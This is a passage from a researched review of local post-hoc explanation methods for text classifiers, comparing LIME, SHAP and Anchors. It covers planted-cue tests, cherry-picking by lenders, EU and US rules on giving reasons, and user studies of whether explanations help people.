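| LIME's coefficient changes sign with the bandwidth | the same bandwidth |
| LIME and SHAP rank words differently on a linear score with independent words | the same baseline |
| Marginal and conditional SHAP differ | the same treatment of correlated words |
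| Anchors drops "very" at its fifth occurrence, but LIME does not | deleting all occurrences of a word together |
| Anchors returns different, equally short and precise anchors | nothing, although listing all of them would reveal the tie |
| LIME ranks words by amount, while Anchors looks for a sufficient set | nothing |

For the patient's message, the calculations were already exact, so only the second step matters. Matching the baselines removes the disagreement between LIME and SHAP. If Anchors also deleted all occurrences of a word together, "pain" and "chest" would each be enough to keep the message urgent, so Anchors could return either word. LIME would still rank "pain" first, by 2.4 to 2.0, because it adds more to the score. Neither more copies nor different settings would remove this last difference.

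## Whether results on simple models carry over to complex ones

People rarely need LIME or Anchors to understand a logistic regression. They use these methods on neural networks, whose calculations nobody can follow by hand, so tests on simple models matter to them only if the results carry over. If a method misdescribes a simple model because of a real defect, that is usually a good reason to distrust it on complex models. Describing a simple model correctly is a much weaker reason to trust it on complex ones.

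### Why failures carry over

LIME and Anchors use only a classifier's outputs. If a neural network and a small decision tree give the same output for every altered copy of a text, they receive the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. A network could easily learn to require both "very" and "good". Anchors would then drop "very" at its fifth occurrence, as it does for the tree, but the user would have no visible rule to compare the anchor with. Faults in sampling and search also carry over. An anchor for a network may contain a word the network ignores, and the user could not detect the mistake by checking for a coefficient of zero, as they could with a linear model.

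This argument shows what can go wrong on a complex model, but not how often it does. Some failures also depend on a quirk of the simple model. LIME's coefficient for "fine" changed sign as the bandwidth changed because of the rescaling of TF-IDF values, a step many neural networks do not have.

When two methods disagree because they measure different things, that difference also carries over to complex models, but it is no reason to distrust either method. LIME and SHAP ranked "pain" and "chest" differently because they used different baselines, and replacing the clinic's logistic regression with a network would not change those baselines. Someone who counts SHAP's ranking on the logistic regression as a failure will therefore distrust SHAP on the network for the wrong reason.

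### Anchors on neural networks

Lopardo and colleagues tested whether one result about linear models also holds for neural networks. On a linear classifier, Anchors tends to pick words in order of λ_j × v_j, the weight per occurrence. A neural network has no fixed coefficients, but close to a given review it behaves roughly like a linear model whose coefficients are the slopes of the network's output with respect to each word's TF-IDF value. The researchers therefore predicted that Anchors would pick words in order of slope × v_j.

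They trained networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, each about 90% accurate, and ran Anchors ten times on every review that a network classified as positive. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity between the anchors and the predicted words, and includes the earlier logistic regression figures for comparison. The figures in brackets cover only reviews with a predicted probability below 0.75.

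| Model | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.69 (0.82) | 0.35 (0.80) | 0.32 (0.59) |
| 3 layers | 0.68 (0.74) | 0.50 (0.82) | 0.45 (0.68) |
| 10 layers | 0.76 (0.83) | 0.56 (0.69) | 0.55 (0.81) |
| 20 layers | 0.73 (–) | 0.60 (–) | 0.63 (0.74) |

The prediction fits the networks about as well as it fits logistic regression, and on the longer reviews it fits them better. The fit varies widely between reviews, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3, so small differences between rows mean little. Lopardo and colleagues call the result somewhat surprising because they would have expected word counts to matter too. They conjecture that the same rule holds for any classifier whose output is differentiable.

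A slope describes the effect of a tiny change, but Anchors removes about half of the words outside the anchor, so the match suggests that these networks stay close to linear even under large deletions. It also means that when a network's prediction is confident, Anchors chooses the anchor almost at random, as it does for simple models.

These networks still received TF-IDF values, so they could not use word order. Unlike bag-of-words models, models that read a text as a sequence have to process Anchors' placeholder as part of a sentence that no longer makes sense. Lopardo and colleagues note that such unrealistic text can cause a classifier to make wrong predictions. They report that their results also hold when BERT supplies real words instead of the placeholder.

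### Why successes may not carry over

A linear score makes many of a method's settings irrelevant, so it cannot test them. With an empty text as the baseline, LIME and SHAP give every word the same score on a linear model without rescaling. That agreement can disappear as soon as two words interact. Suppose a network has learned that "not" reverses "good", and it scores the review "not good" and its shortened versions as follows:

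| Words left | Score |
|---|---|
| not, good | −1 |
| good | +2 |
| not | 0 |
| none | 0 |

At its default bandwidth, LIME gives the empty text almost no weight. Its coefficient for "good" is therefore about −1, because deleting "good" from the full review raises the score from −1 to 0. SHAP averages over both orders of adding the words. "Good" adds 2 when it comes first and −1 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is +0.5. The two methods give the word opposite signs, although they use the same baseline and both are computed correctly. Testing them only on linear models, where they agree perfectly, would not have revealed this disagreement.

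Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, state the general worry as a theorem. Their analysis, first released in 2025, concerns what a user can learn from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. It starts with all the functions the model might be, given what the user already knows, and keeps those that make the observed prediction. The explanation then narrows this set to the functions for which the same explanation would be valid.

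An explanation is informative if this narrowing can rule out some pattern of predictions on other inputs. More precisely, there must be a nonzero probability of drawing a random sample of inputs on which the remaining functions can produce fewer patterns of predictions than were possible before the explanation.

If the user knows that a model is linear, its slope at any point and one prediction determine it completely. But if the user knows only that the model stays within a tiny distance ε of a linear function, the slope at a single point may have nothing to do with the overall trend, because a very small wiggle can still be very steep. The slope is then uninformative, even though the model's predictions are almost identical to those of a linear one.

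Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the input | all differentiable functions | functions with limited slopes that change at a limited rate |
| SHAP (marginal) | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision between 0 and 1 | trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
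| Anchor with precision of exactly 1 | – | trees of any depth |
| Any input with the opposite decision | trees of any depth, differentiable functions | trees of limited depth |
| The nearest input with the opposite decision | – | trees of any depth, differentiable functions |

SHAP fails even when the model is a sum of separate parts, one per feature, if each part is a tree of unlimited depth. In such a model, SHAP correctly recovers what each feature adds at the explained input, relative to its average contribution, but the feature may add something quite different at a slightly different value. More explanations do not solve the problem, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them, provided that any anchors do not overlap.

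An anchor with a precision of exactly 1 is an exception because the classifier makes the same decision throughout the region the anchor covers. "Chest" was a perfect anchor for the patient's message, which was short enough to check every deletion. Users rarely have that guarantee for longer texts.

The theorem sets a demanding standard because it considers only what a user can exclude with certainty. An explanation might still make some behaviour more probable. Günther and colleagues also restrict their proofs to tabular data and leave text for future work. Their argument about SHAP relies on continuous features, for which two inputs almost never share an exact value. In a bag of words, most documents share a count of zero for most words, so that proof does not transfer directly.

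Still, the analysis explains why a good result on a logistic regression is weak evidence about a neural network. Users of a logistic regression know the model is simple, and much of what they learn from an explanation depends on knowing this. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues has a similar condition. Günther and colleagues recommend supplementing explanations with information about how complex or stable the model is. The match between anchors and slopes is a step towards such information for the networks Lopardo and colleagues trained, but not for networks in general.

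### How much methods disagree on larger models

Krishna and colleagues measured disagreement on both simple and complex models. They also interviewed 25 data scientists who used local explanations in their daily work at three American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often found that the methods disagreed. Most looked at the top five to ten features. Interviewees counted explanations as disagreeing if those features differed (21 people), pushed the prediction in different directions (19) or came in a different order (18). Sixteen also cared about the order of particular pairs, such as salary and credit score.

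The researchers then compared six explanation methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based ones. They used two tabular datasets, a dataset of news sentences and a dataset of photographs. On the tabular data they trained a logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees. On the news sentences they trained an LSTM, a network that reads words in sequence, and it sorted the sentences into four topics with 91% accuracy.

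On the news sentences, the comparison covered each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. Rank agreement, the share of these words that two methods rank in the same position, was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so on average at most about one of the 11 positions matched for those pairs.

Krishna and colleagues overstate the disagreement when they read this as a difference in more than 90% of the top words. If one method puts a single extra word at the top of another method's list, every later word moves down one place, and rank agreement falls to zero even though the two top-eleven lists share ten words. Measures that ignore exact positions showed more agreement. Plain slopes and slopes multiplied by the input shared 61% of their top words, whereas two random lists would share about 25%. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6, and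 Kernel SHAP's was between 0.2 and 0.4.

Sampling noise is unlikely to explain most of this disagreement, because the researchers increased the number of altered copies until the scores stopped changing much, at 500 for LIME and Kernel SHAP on text.

A logistic regression was available for comparison with the neural network on the tabular data, but not on the news data. The explanation methods disagreed about as much on the neural network as on the logistic regression, or more, for both tabular datasets and all the measures. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity, because a complex model is harder to approximate and different methods may then go wrong in different ways.

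Their own results only partly support this idea. Disagreement was also stronger on credit data with 20 features than on data about criminal defendants with 7, for the same types of model. The number of features could therefore account for much of the disagreement on text. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90, even though the classifier was a deep network. Both methods scored a limited number of image segments there instead of individual pixels.

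Part of the pattern on the neural network had a simpler cause. On the tabular data, plain slopes agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the input, and slopes multiplied by the input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients. Agreement between the two groups was poor for both the logistic regression and the network. On a linear score, the first group gives coefficients and the second gives contributions. This difference seems to carry over to the more complex model, as expected, since the two groups measure different things.

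### How practitioners choose between explanations

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. The explanations were for the neural network's predictions about criminal defendants. For each pair of methods, the researchers chose the defendant for whom the two rankings matched best. Even so, in 68% of cases participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

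When participants saw any disagreement, they had to say which explanation they would rely on, and 38% of their answers were "it depends". They favoured Kernel SHAP most, choosing it in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, compared with 7% for slopes multiplied by the input. A third of their reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or a more recent publication date. Another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. About a quarter were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

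Fourteen participants said they met disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite method or good documentation, and five had no way of resolving the conflict. These 12 people are the 86% that Krishna and colleagues highlight. The other two used a measure of faithfulness, which is more principled, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that there are many such measures too, and that users have little guidance in choosing among them.

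### Planting the answer in the text

The participants could not find out which explanation was right, because nobody knew what the network relied on. Researchers can partly solve this problem by planting a cue in the training data that any accurate model has to use.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, first weaken the original link between text and label by keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. Without the cue, a model's expected accuracy then cannot exceed the larger of r and 1 − r, which is 50% when r = 0.5.

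In one set of text experiments, researchers randomly labelled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative. They then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in the reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A network that reached 97% accuracy must have relied on these articles, because nothing else in the reviews predicted the labels. The articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the network's attention. This may be because the network computes attention after mixing information from neighbouring words, so the weight on a noun may reflect the article before it.

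Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone. These models found the articles almost perfectly. When the researchers made only the articles in one half of each review informative and chose the others at random, one type of rationale model often selected uninformative articles and missed informative ones.

LIME and SHAP were tested only on images, where the cue was a change such as a watermark or a blurred area. SHAP did best, but on average it gave only 69% of its total score to the altered area, which covered 40% of the image. None of the methods consistently came close to 100%. Zhou and colleagues recommend that before explaining a real model, developers train one that is certain to use a known feature and check that their method finds it.

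*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) did include LIME in its tests on text. In its opening example, which uses a real model and one film review, a gradient-based method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any word, while LIME gave it the lowest.

They inserted artificial words into reviews and online comments and set the labels to match, using three kinds of cue:

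- **Single word:** one marker means a positive label and another a negative one.
- **Word in context:** the markers count only if a third special word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both markers are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

A logistic regression on word counts could not learn the ordered pair, because both orders give the same counts. This kind of test can therefore reveal problems that no white-box test on a bag-of-words model would show.

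Bastings and colleagues checked that their models used the planted cues. LSTM and BERT classifiers trained on the altered data scored at least 99.7% on new texts with cues, while classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%. They then measured how many of the planted words appeared at the top of each explanation's ranked list of words, and how far down the list a user had to read to find them all.

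Some of the most popular versions of the methods did badly even on simple cues, while one that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT. Choices such as which baseline to use, or whether to explain the score or the probability, could change the results considerably. The same choices make methods differ on a logistic regression, but here some of them led to missed cues.

Artificial markers also avoid a weakness of the gender benchmark by Wilming and colleagues, because BERT has no prior associations with such markers. This makes it easier to attribute a missed marker to the explanation rather than the model.

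A planted cue determines which words matter, but not how much each one matters. If a review contains ten informative articles and any one of them would be enough, Anchors could return one and SHAP could divide the credit among all ten, and both would be correct. Planted cues are therefore useful for detecting defects, such as a high score for an irrelevant word, but not very useful for choosing between methods that define importance differently.

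### Retrained models and human readers

Random choices during training can give a neural network different weights each time it is trained. Tests on logistic regression hardly cover this variation, because a logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution for a given dataset, so retraining it changes almost nothing.

Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, compared how much explanations vary between models with how much they vary between people. They trained CamemBERT, a French language model, 100 times to tell news articles from opinion pieces, changing only the random seed. They explained its predictions for ten short texts with a method that always gives the same result for the same model, so any differences between the explanations came from the models. Up to 42 people classified the same texts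 and highlighted the words that had led to their decision.

For eight of the ten texts, all 100 models made the same prediction, but their explanations differed. Bogaert and colleagues measured similarity by correlating each explanation with the average of the others. People agreed more than the models did about the single most important word, but less when the comparison included every word. For the texts the researchers examined in detail, similarity between models levelled off at 0.6 to 0.8 for news and 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion.

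People and models also relied on different cues. For one news article, people mostly highlighted sources, dates and figures, while the models gave more importance to quotation marks and the verb "commente" ("comments"). When the researchers sorted the models' scores into the same four levels people had used, the two patterns of variation became more alike. They warn that part of this gain may be an artefact, because coarser categories can raise correlations by themselves.

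This variation is separate from disagreement between methods, but it limits what a test on one network can show. Zhou and colleagues found similar variation when they retrained their attention model ten more times. In one experiment, the informative articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points between runs. A method that finds a planted cue in one trained network may miss it in the next, so developers need to repeat the test over several training runs.

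CamemBERT has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, so these results are weak evidence about current language models. Bogaert and colleagues also left out explanations that a language model writes itself, because the same model can justify the same prediction differently each time. Anyone comparing such explanations with LIME or SHAP would first have to measure how much the model's explanations vary between attempts.

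## Whether post-hoc explanations can be used in high-stakes text decisions

Organisations use text classifiers to help decide which patients a nurse calls back first, which applications a person reads and which posts a platform removes. Staff need explanations to judge whether to follow the classifier, and the people affected need them to understand or contest the decision. If two explanation methods highlight different words as important, staff may trust a prediction they should have checked, and a refused applicant may correct the wrong part of their application.

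### Replacing the black box

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that organisations should make high-stakes decisions with interpretable models, which need no separate explanation. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for people to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. In her view, a separate explanation of a black box must be partly wrong, because if it always matched the black box, the organisation could use the explanation as its model instead. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and users don't know which.

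The first part of this argument applies to explanations that try to reproduce a whole model. A local explanation can be exactly right about one decision and still be much simpler than the model. In the patient's message about chest pain, for example, keeping the word "chest" guaranteed an urgent classification. The second part is harder to answer, because users of a complex model usually cannot tell accurate explanations from inaccurate ones.

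An approximation can also reproduce a model's output while relying on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations. LIME and marginal SHAP are less prone to this mistake, because they change the classifier's own inputs and record how its output changes.

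Rudin calls it a myth that black boxes are more accurate on structured data with meaningful features, though accuracy is the usual defence for using them. A model with three rules about age, sex and past offences predicts new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She suggests this is because most datasets allow many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large set of such models probably includes a simple one. She proposes that regulators forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

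This evidence does not transfer directly to text, where meaning often depends on word order, which a bag of words discards. For images, which raise a similar problem, Rudin points to neural networks that classify a picture by comparing its parts with typical examples, called prototypes. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, built a related model for sentences from film reviews. Its accuracy was 80.6%, against 80.9% for an ordinary neural network. But a neural network still calculates which sentences are similar. In one case it matched a sentence about a "bittersweet film" to one about a director's editing, and the explanation gave no clear reason for the match.

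### Choosing which words to show

Even a logistic regression on word counts is hard to present to an applicant. It may have tens of thousands of weights, and several hundred of them may affect the score of one long document. Rudin notes that people can handle only about five to nine items at once. She prefers sparse models, which use few features, but a classifier limited to a handful of words would miss most of what people write.

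She also describes large models whose individual decisions can still be explained briefly. Such a model might refuse a loan if any of several hundred rules is true, for example "at least one recent late payment and a high share of late payments". One true rule fully justifies the refusal, so the lender needs to show only that rule. But if an applicant meets several rules, the lender has to choose which one to show.

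A linear model always requires such a choice. Suppose a lender scores the business plan that each applicant writes and refuses the loan unless the score is above zero. To keep the example small, the model uses only three words and has an intercept of zero. One applicant's plan has a score of −2.0:

| Word | Count × weight | Contribution | Average contribution, all applicants | Average contribution, applicants who only just passed |
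|---|---|---|---|---|
| overdue | 2 × −0.6 | −1.20 | −0.90 | −0.72 |
| temporary | 1 × −0.8 | −0.80 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| contract | 0 × +1.0 | 0 | +0.50 | +0.90 |

If the lender can show only one word, three reasonable rules give three different answers. "Overdue" has the most negative contribution. Compared with all applicants, this applicant's largest shortfall is 0.72, on "temporary". Compared with applicants who only just passed, it is 0.90, on "contract", a word the plan doesn't contain. Anchors wouldn't help, because no deletion can raise the score above zero, so any word would count as a perfect anchor for the refusal.

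Replacing a black box with a readable model therefore removes approximation errors, but the lender still has to decide what to tell people. Rudin's argument is strongest when the reader can see the whole model, as with her three rules, and weaker when someone has to select parts of the model to fit it on a page.

### Opposed interests

The choice of explanation matters more when the people giving and receiving it have opposed interests. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call these settings adversarial and distinguish them from cooperative ones. A company that builds a diagnostic tool and the doctors who use it both want explanations that reveal mistakes. A bank that refuses an applicant has a reason to choose an explanation that is hard to contest, because the applicant may use it to challenge the decision.

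Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that let a provider influence an explanation: the method, its settings, the exact model and the reference data. They demonstrate each on tabular data:

- Four explanation methods gave markedly different accounts of one prediction by the same model of people's incomes.
- With a common black-box model of credit risk, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
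- A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of their predictions about diabetes, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each.
- In an artificial example with two groups of people, comparing a person with everyone instead of with their own group moved almost all of SHAP's credit from one feature to another.

A provider can defend many of these options as reasonable, so an outsider cannot easily show that a particular choice was dishonest. Bordt and colleagues conclude that local post-hoc explanations are either trivial or harmful in adversarial settings, but that they are still useful for finding faults in a model or for scientific exploration.

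The lender in the example has much of the same freedom. Suppose "temporary" mostly comes from the phrase "temporary visa", and the lender would rather not discuss it. The lender can show "overdue" and truthfully say that no other word lowered the score more. Anyone can see that "temporary" also counts against applicants if the lender publishes the model, but the model's simplicity doesn't protect applicants if the weights are secret. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they know of no research that tests this in an adversarial setting.

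They also advise an examiner who can query a classifier to ignore the provider's explanations and test the decisions directly. An examiner of the lender could submit the same plan with and without "temporary visa" and compare the scores. This is good advice for a regulator, and testing a linear model this way takes very few queries. It helps the applicant less, who usually cannot run queries and still needs a reason for the refusal.

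### Detecting cherry-picked explanations

An auditor might try to catch a provider who selects explanations dishonestly. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, first define the offence. Let F be the set of models the provider considers and A the set of explanation methods. For a person x, the available explanations are

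E(x) = { a_f(x) : f ∈ F, a ∈ A },

where a_f(x) is the explanation that method a produces for model f. A utility function u(x, e) scores each explanation e, for instance by how few features it changes, and a fixed rule breaks ties. An explanation is cherry-picked if any other in E(x) ranks above it.

The loan example shows why the ranking needs a tie-breaking rule. If one edit means adding or deleting a single occurrence of a word, the applicant needs at least three edits to get above zero, and five combinations of three edits work, such as adding "contract" three times, or adding it once and deleting both uses of "overdue". Three of the five don't change "temporary", so a lender that promises the smallest number of edits can still choose an explanation that omits the word. Hinns and colleagues regard frequent ties as a sign that the provider's criterion may be unsound.

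A provider can also look at the explanations first and then choose the criterion for selecting one. In one example, a woman has been refused a loan, and any one of five changes to her details would reverse the decision. The change that alters the fewest features includes her gender. If the provider instead measures distance on rescaled features, the closest change involves her income, type of employment and age, but not her gender. Both criteria are standard, so neither choice looks suspicious.

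Using a random forest trained on census data about income, Hinns and colleagues then simulated a provider who withheld any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to minimise distance, an auditor with the code could rerun the procedure and find better explanations that the provider had not reported. When the provider claimed to minimise the number of changed features, the auditor could detect the deception in none of the first ten cases and only 8 of the first 100.

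An auditor with full access to the code and random seeds still cannot rule out that the provider tried other settings and did not disclose them. Auditors without the full procedure have even less evidence. The researchers compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any feature and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so its explanations looked better by that measure. Random variation between runs often outweighed the effect of hiding the sensitive features.

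Simple models are again easier to audit, because some sets of explanations cannot be true of them. With a linear score and no rescaling, adding a given word either helps every applicant or harms every applicant. If a lender claims to use such a model but tells one applicant that adding "contract" would help and another that it would hurt, the two explanations cannot both come from that model.

### Fixing the question in advance

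Because dishonest selection is so hard to detect afterwards, Hinns and colleagues recommend limiting the provider's choices beforehand. Providers would disclose their methods, settings, random seeds and computing budgets, and regulators would agree on standards for each field, such as banking. Limiting choices in this way is also the best defence against the charge that post-hoc explanations are arbitrary. If the methods disagree because they measure different things, stating in advance what will be measured leaves much less room for disagreement.

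For a linear text model, the declaration can be short. The lender could promise to name the three words whose contributions to the score fall furthest below the previous year's average for all applicants, breaking ties alphabetically. Anyone with the weights and the averages could then check every explanation. For a neural network, the declaration would also have to cover how the method alters the text and how many altered copies it uses, and some sampling error would remain. Either declaration would improve on the personal rules of thumb that many data scientists rely on when explanations conflict.

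A lender that knows its own model can choose a rule in advance that rarely names "temporary", and then follow it honestly. The definition of cherry-picking depends on someone having already settled on a sound criterion, so a regulator or an industry standard is a better source for the rule than the lender. Even when the rule is published, an applicant who learns that "contract" was the largest shortfall may not realise that the comparison was with people who only just passed.

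### Legal duties to give reasons

Existing law only partly settles the question. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues found no general right to an explanation in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The GDPR does entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic" of certain fully automated decisions, but the meaning of that phrase was still disputed at the time.

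On 27 February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified what companies must explain about automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, Case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. A company that claims such information is a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

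This ruling is relevant to both sides of the argument about interpretable models. The explanation must describe what the company actually did, so a plausible but unfaithful one should not satisfy the ruling. But a lender could not meet the duty just by sending an applicant a list of 30,000 weights. It would have to select the relevant information and explain it, and the judgment does not prescribe LIME, SHAP or any other method for doing so. The suggestion about different data resembles a counterfactual explanation, a kind that Hinns and colleagues found easy to cherry-pick.

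Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation of decisions that are based on certain high-risk AI systems and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. These include systems used for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. A person who believes such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not require a score for each feature.

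These rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect before December 2027.

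American credit law is more specific about how to choose reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal. When the refusal is based on a credit score, the regulation's official commentary does not require any one method of choosing them, but describes two acceptable ones. In both, the lender identifies the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. The average is taken over either all applicants or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Any other method that produces substantially similar results is also acceptable.

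These are the last two columns of the loan table. The method based on all applicants ranks words as SHAP does with an average baseline, and puts "temporary" first. The method based on applicants near the pass mark puts "contract" first. The commentary thus accepts that the choice of baseline can change the order of the reasons without making either list wrong. It also says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. A three-word model fits within that limit, so both methods could list the same words in a different order, but with thousands of words they could list different words.

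The lender must still give reasons that relate to factors the system actually scored, and may not leave out any principal reason. A list from LIME's text version would be hard to defend here, because it can never include "contract", a word missing from the plan. The commentary was written for conventional credit scores, so applying it to single words in a business plan is an extension. But it shows that a legal rule can allow several explanation methods and still exclude some.

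### Using disagreement as a warning

In a cooperative setting, such as when staff want to catch the classifier's mistakes, a conflict between explanations might be useful. *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that shows LIME, two versions of SHAP and the rules extracted from a random forest side by side, so that experts can investigate where the explanations conflict.

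In a test on 1,000 credit applicants, all the methods linked savings below 100 German marks to bad credit risk. LIME and both versions of SHAP also agreed on the effect of having other instalment plans, but the extracted rules showed the opposite effect. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues advise caution about features on which the methods disagree. Three specialists who tried the interface on weather data all agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, but only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction, and the other two were unsure.

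A conflict of this kind is a reason to look further, but it doesn't measure how uncertain the prediction is. The interface counts every rule that mentions a feature, including rules that affect very few cases, so rule counts and scores can differ simply because they measure different things. LIME and SHAP gave conflicting explanations for the patient's message, although the prediction was not in doubt. Agreement can also mislead. SHAP and Anchors both picked "questionnaire", a word unrelated to urgency.

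Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, train neural networks so that explanations agree, by penalising differences between two gradient-based explanations as well as wrong predictions. On housing data, the share of feature pairs that LIME and SmoothGrad put in the same order rose from 56% to 79%, although neither method was part of the penalty. On electricity data, the networks lost less than two percentage points of accuracy and remained more accurate than linear models.

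This may remove disagreements caused by a network's nonlinearity, but it cannot remove those that arise because the methods answer different questions. The lender's score is already linear, and three rules still select three different words. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that more agreement does not make a model more interpretable. In an adversarial setting, more agreement could even make a selective explanation look better supported than it is.

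### Effects on people's decisions

All these arguments depend on explanations changing what people do. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested this with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed real card payments that were hard for a random forest to classify. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally the score with an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models made of decision trees, and each explanation listed six of the 111 features.

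The methods often chose different features. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53.0% of their six features, LIME and SHAP shared 41.0%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared 23.5%. Two random lists would share about 5%. Half of the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Information shown | Payments reviewed | Accuracy | Share of fraud caught | Seconds per decision |
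|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Data and model's score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |

The analysts were most accurate when they saw neither the score nor an explanation, though they also took the longest. Their accuracy fell when they saw the score alone and seemed to recover partly when an explanation was added, but this gain was not statistically significant. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between the three explanation methods, even though their lists overlapped little.

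That last result is better evidence that explanations can fail to help than that the choice of method is unimportant, even when methods disagree. Jesus and colleagues chose their sample sizes to detect differences of about 15 percentage points, so they could have missed smaller but important ones. With only three analysts and a fixed order of stages, practice or fatigue may also have affected the results.

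Hase and Bansal asked whether explanations help people predict a neural network's behaviour on text. They tested 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics and collected more than 2,100 responses. In one test, students studied examples with explanations and then predicted the network's output for new ones. In the other, they saw an explanation of one prediction and then predicted the network's output for an edited version of the input. The researchers included equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions by the network, so students could not do well by guessing the true label.

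Before seeing explanations, students predicted correctly 62.7% of the time on film reviews and 70.7% of the time on tabular income data. The table shows how much their accuracy changed after they saw explanations, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchors | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
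| Prototypes | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| Steps towards the opposite decision | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| All four together | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

Only LIME on the income data produced a clear improvement. The intervals for text include both a useful benefit and a harmful effect, so the study cannot show that explanations are useless for text. The last row is a weak test of whether people benefit from seeing several methods at once, and it gives the idea little support. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they answered correctly, so an organisation cannot rely on user satisfaction to choose a method.

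One example from the test shows how a correct explanation can fail to help. The network had classified "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchors gave "bittersweet" as the reason. Students then had to predict the output for a version in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words were changed. An anchor describes only texts that contain its words, so this one did not apply to the new version. LIME gave the three changed words such small weights that students had no reason to expect a different output, but the network classified the new version as negative.

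Researchers now often replace human participants with language models, which are cheaper to test. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model used different explanations to predict a text classifier's output. Among explanations based on feature scores, whole sentences helped more than smaller units. Rewriting the top-scoring evidence in more fluent language added very little. If people respond in the same way, a short list of words may be the wrong format for explaining a text decision, whichever method selects the words.

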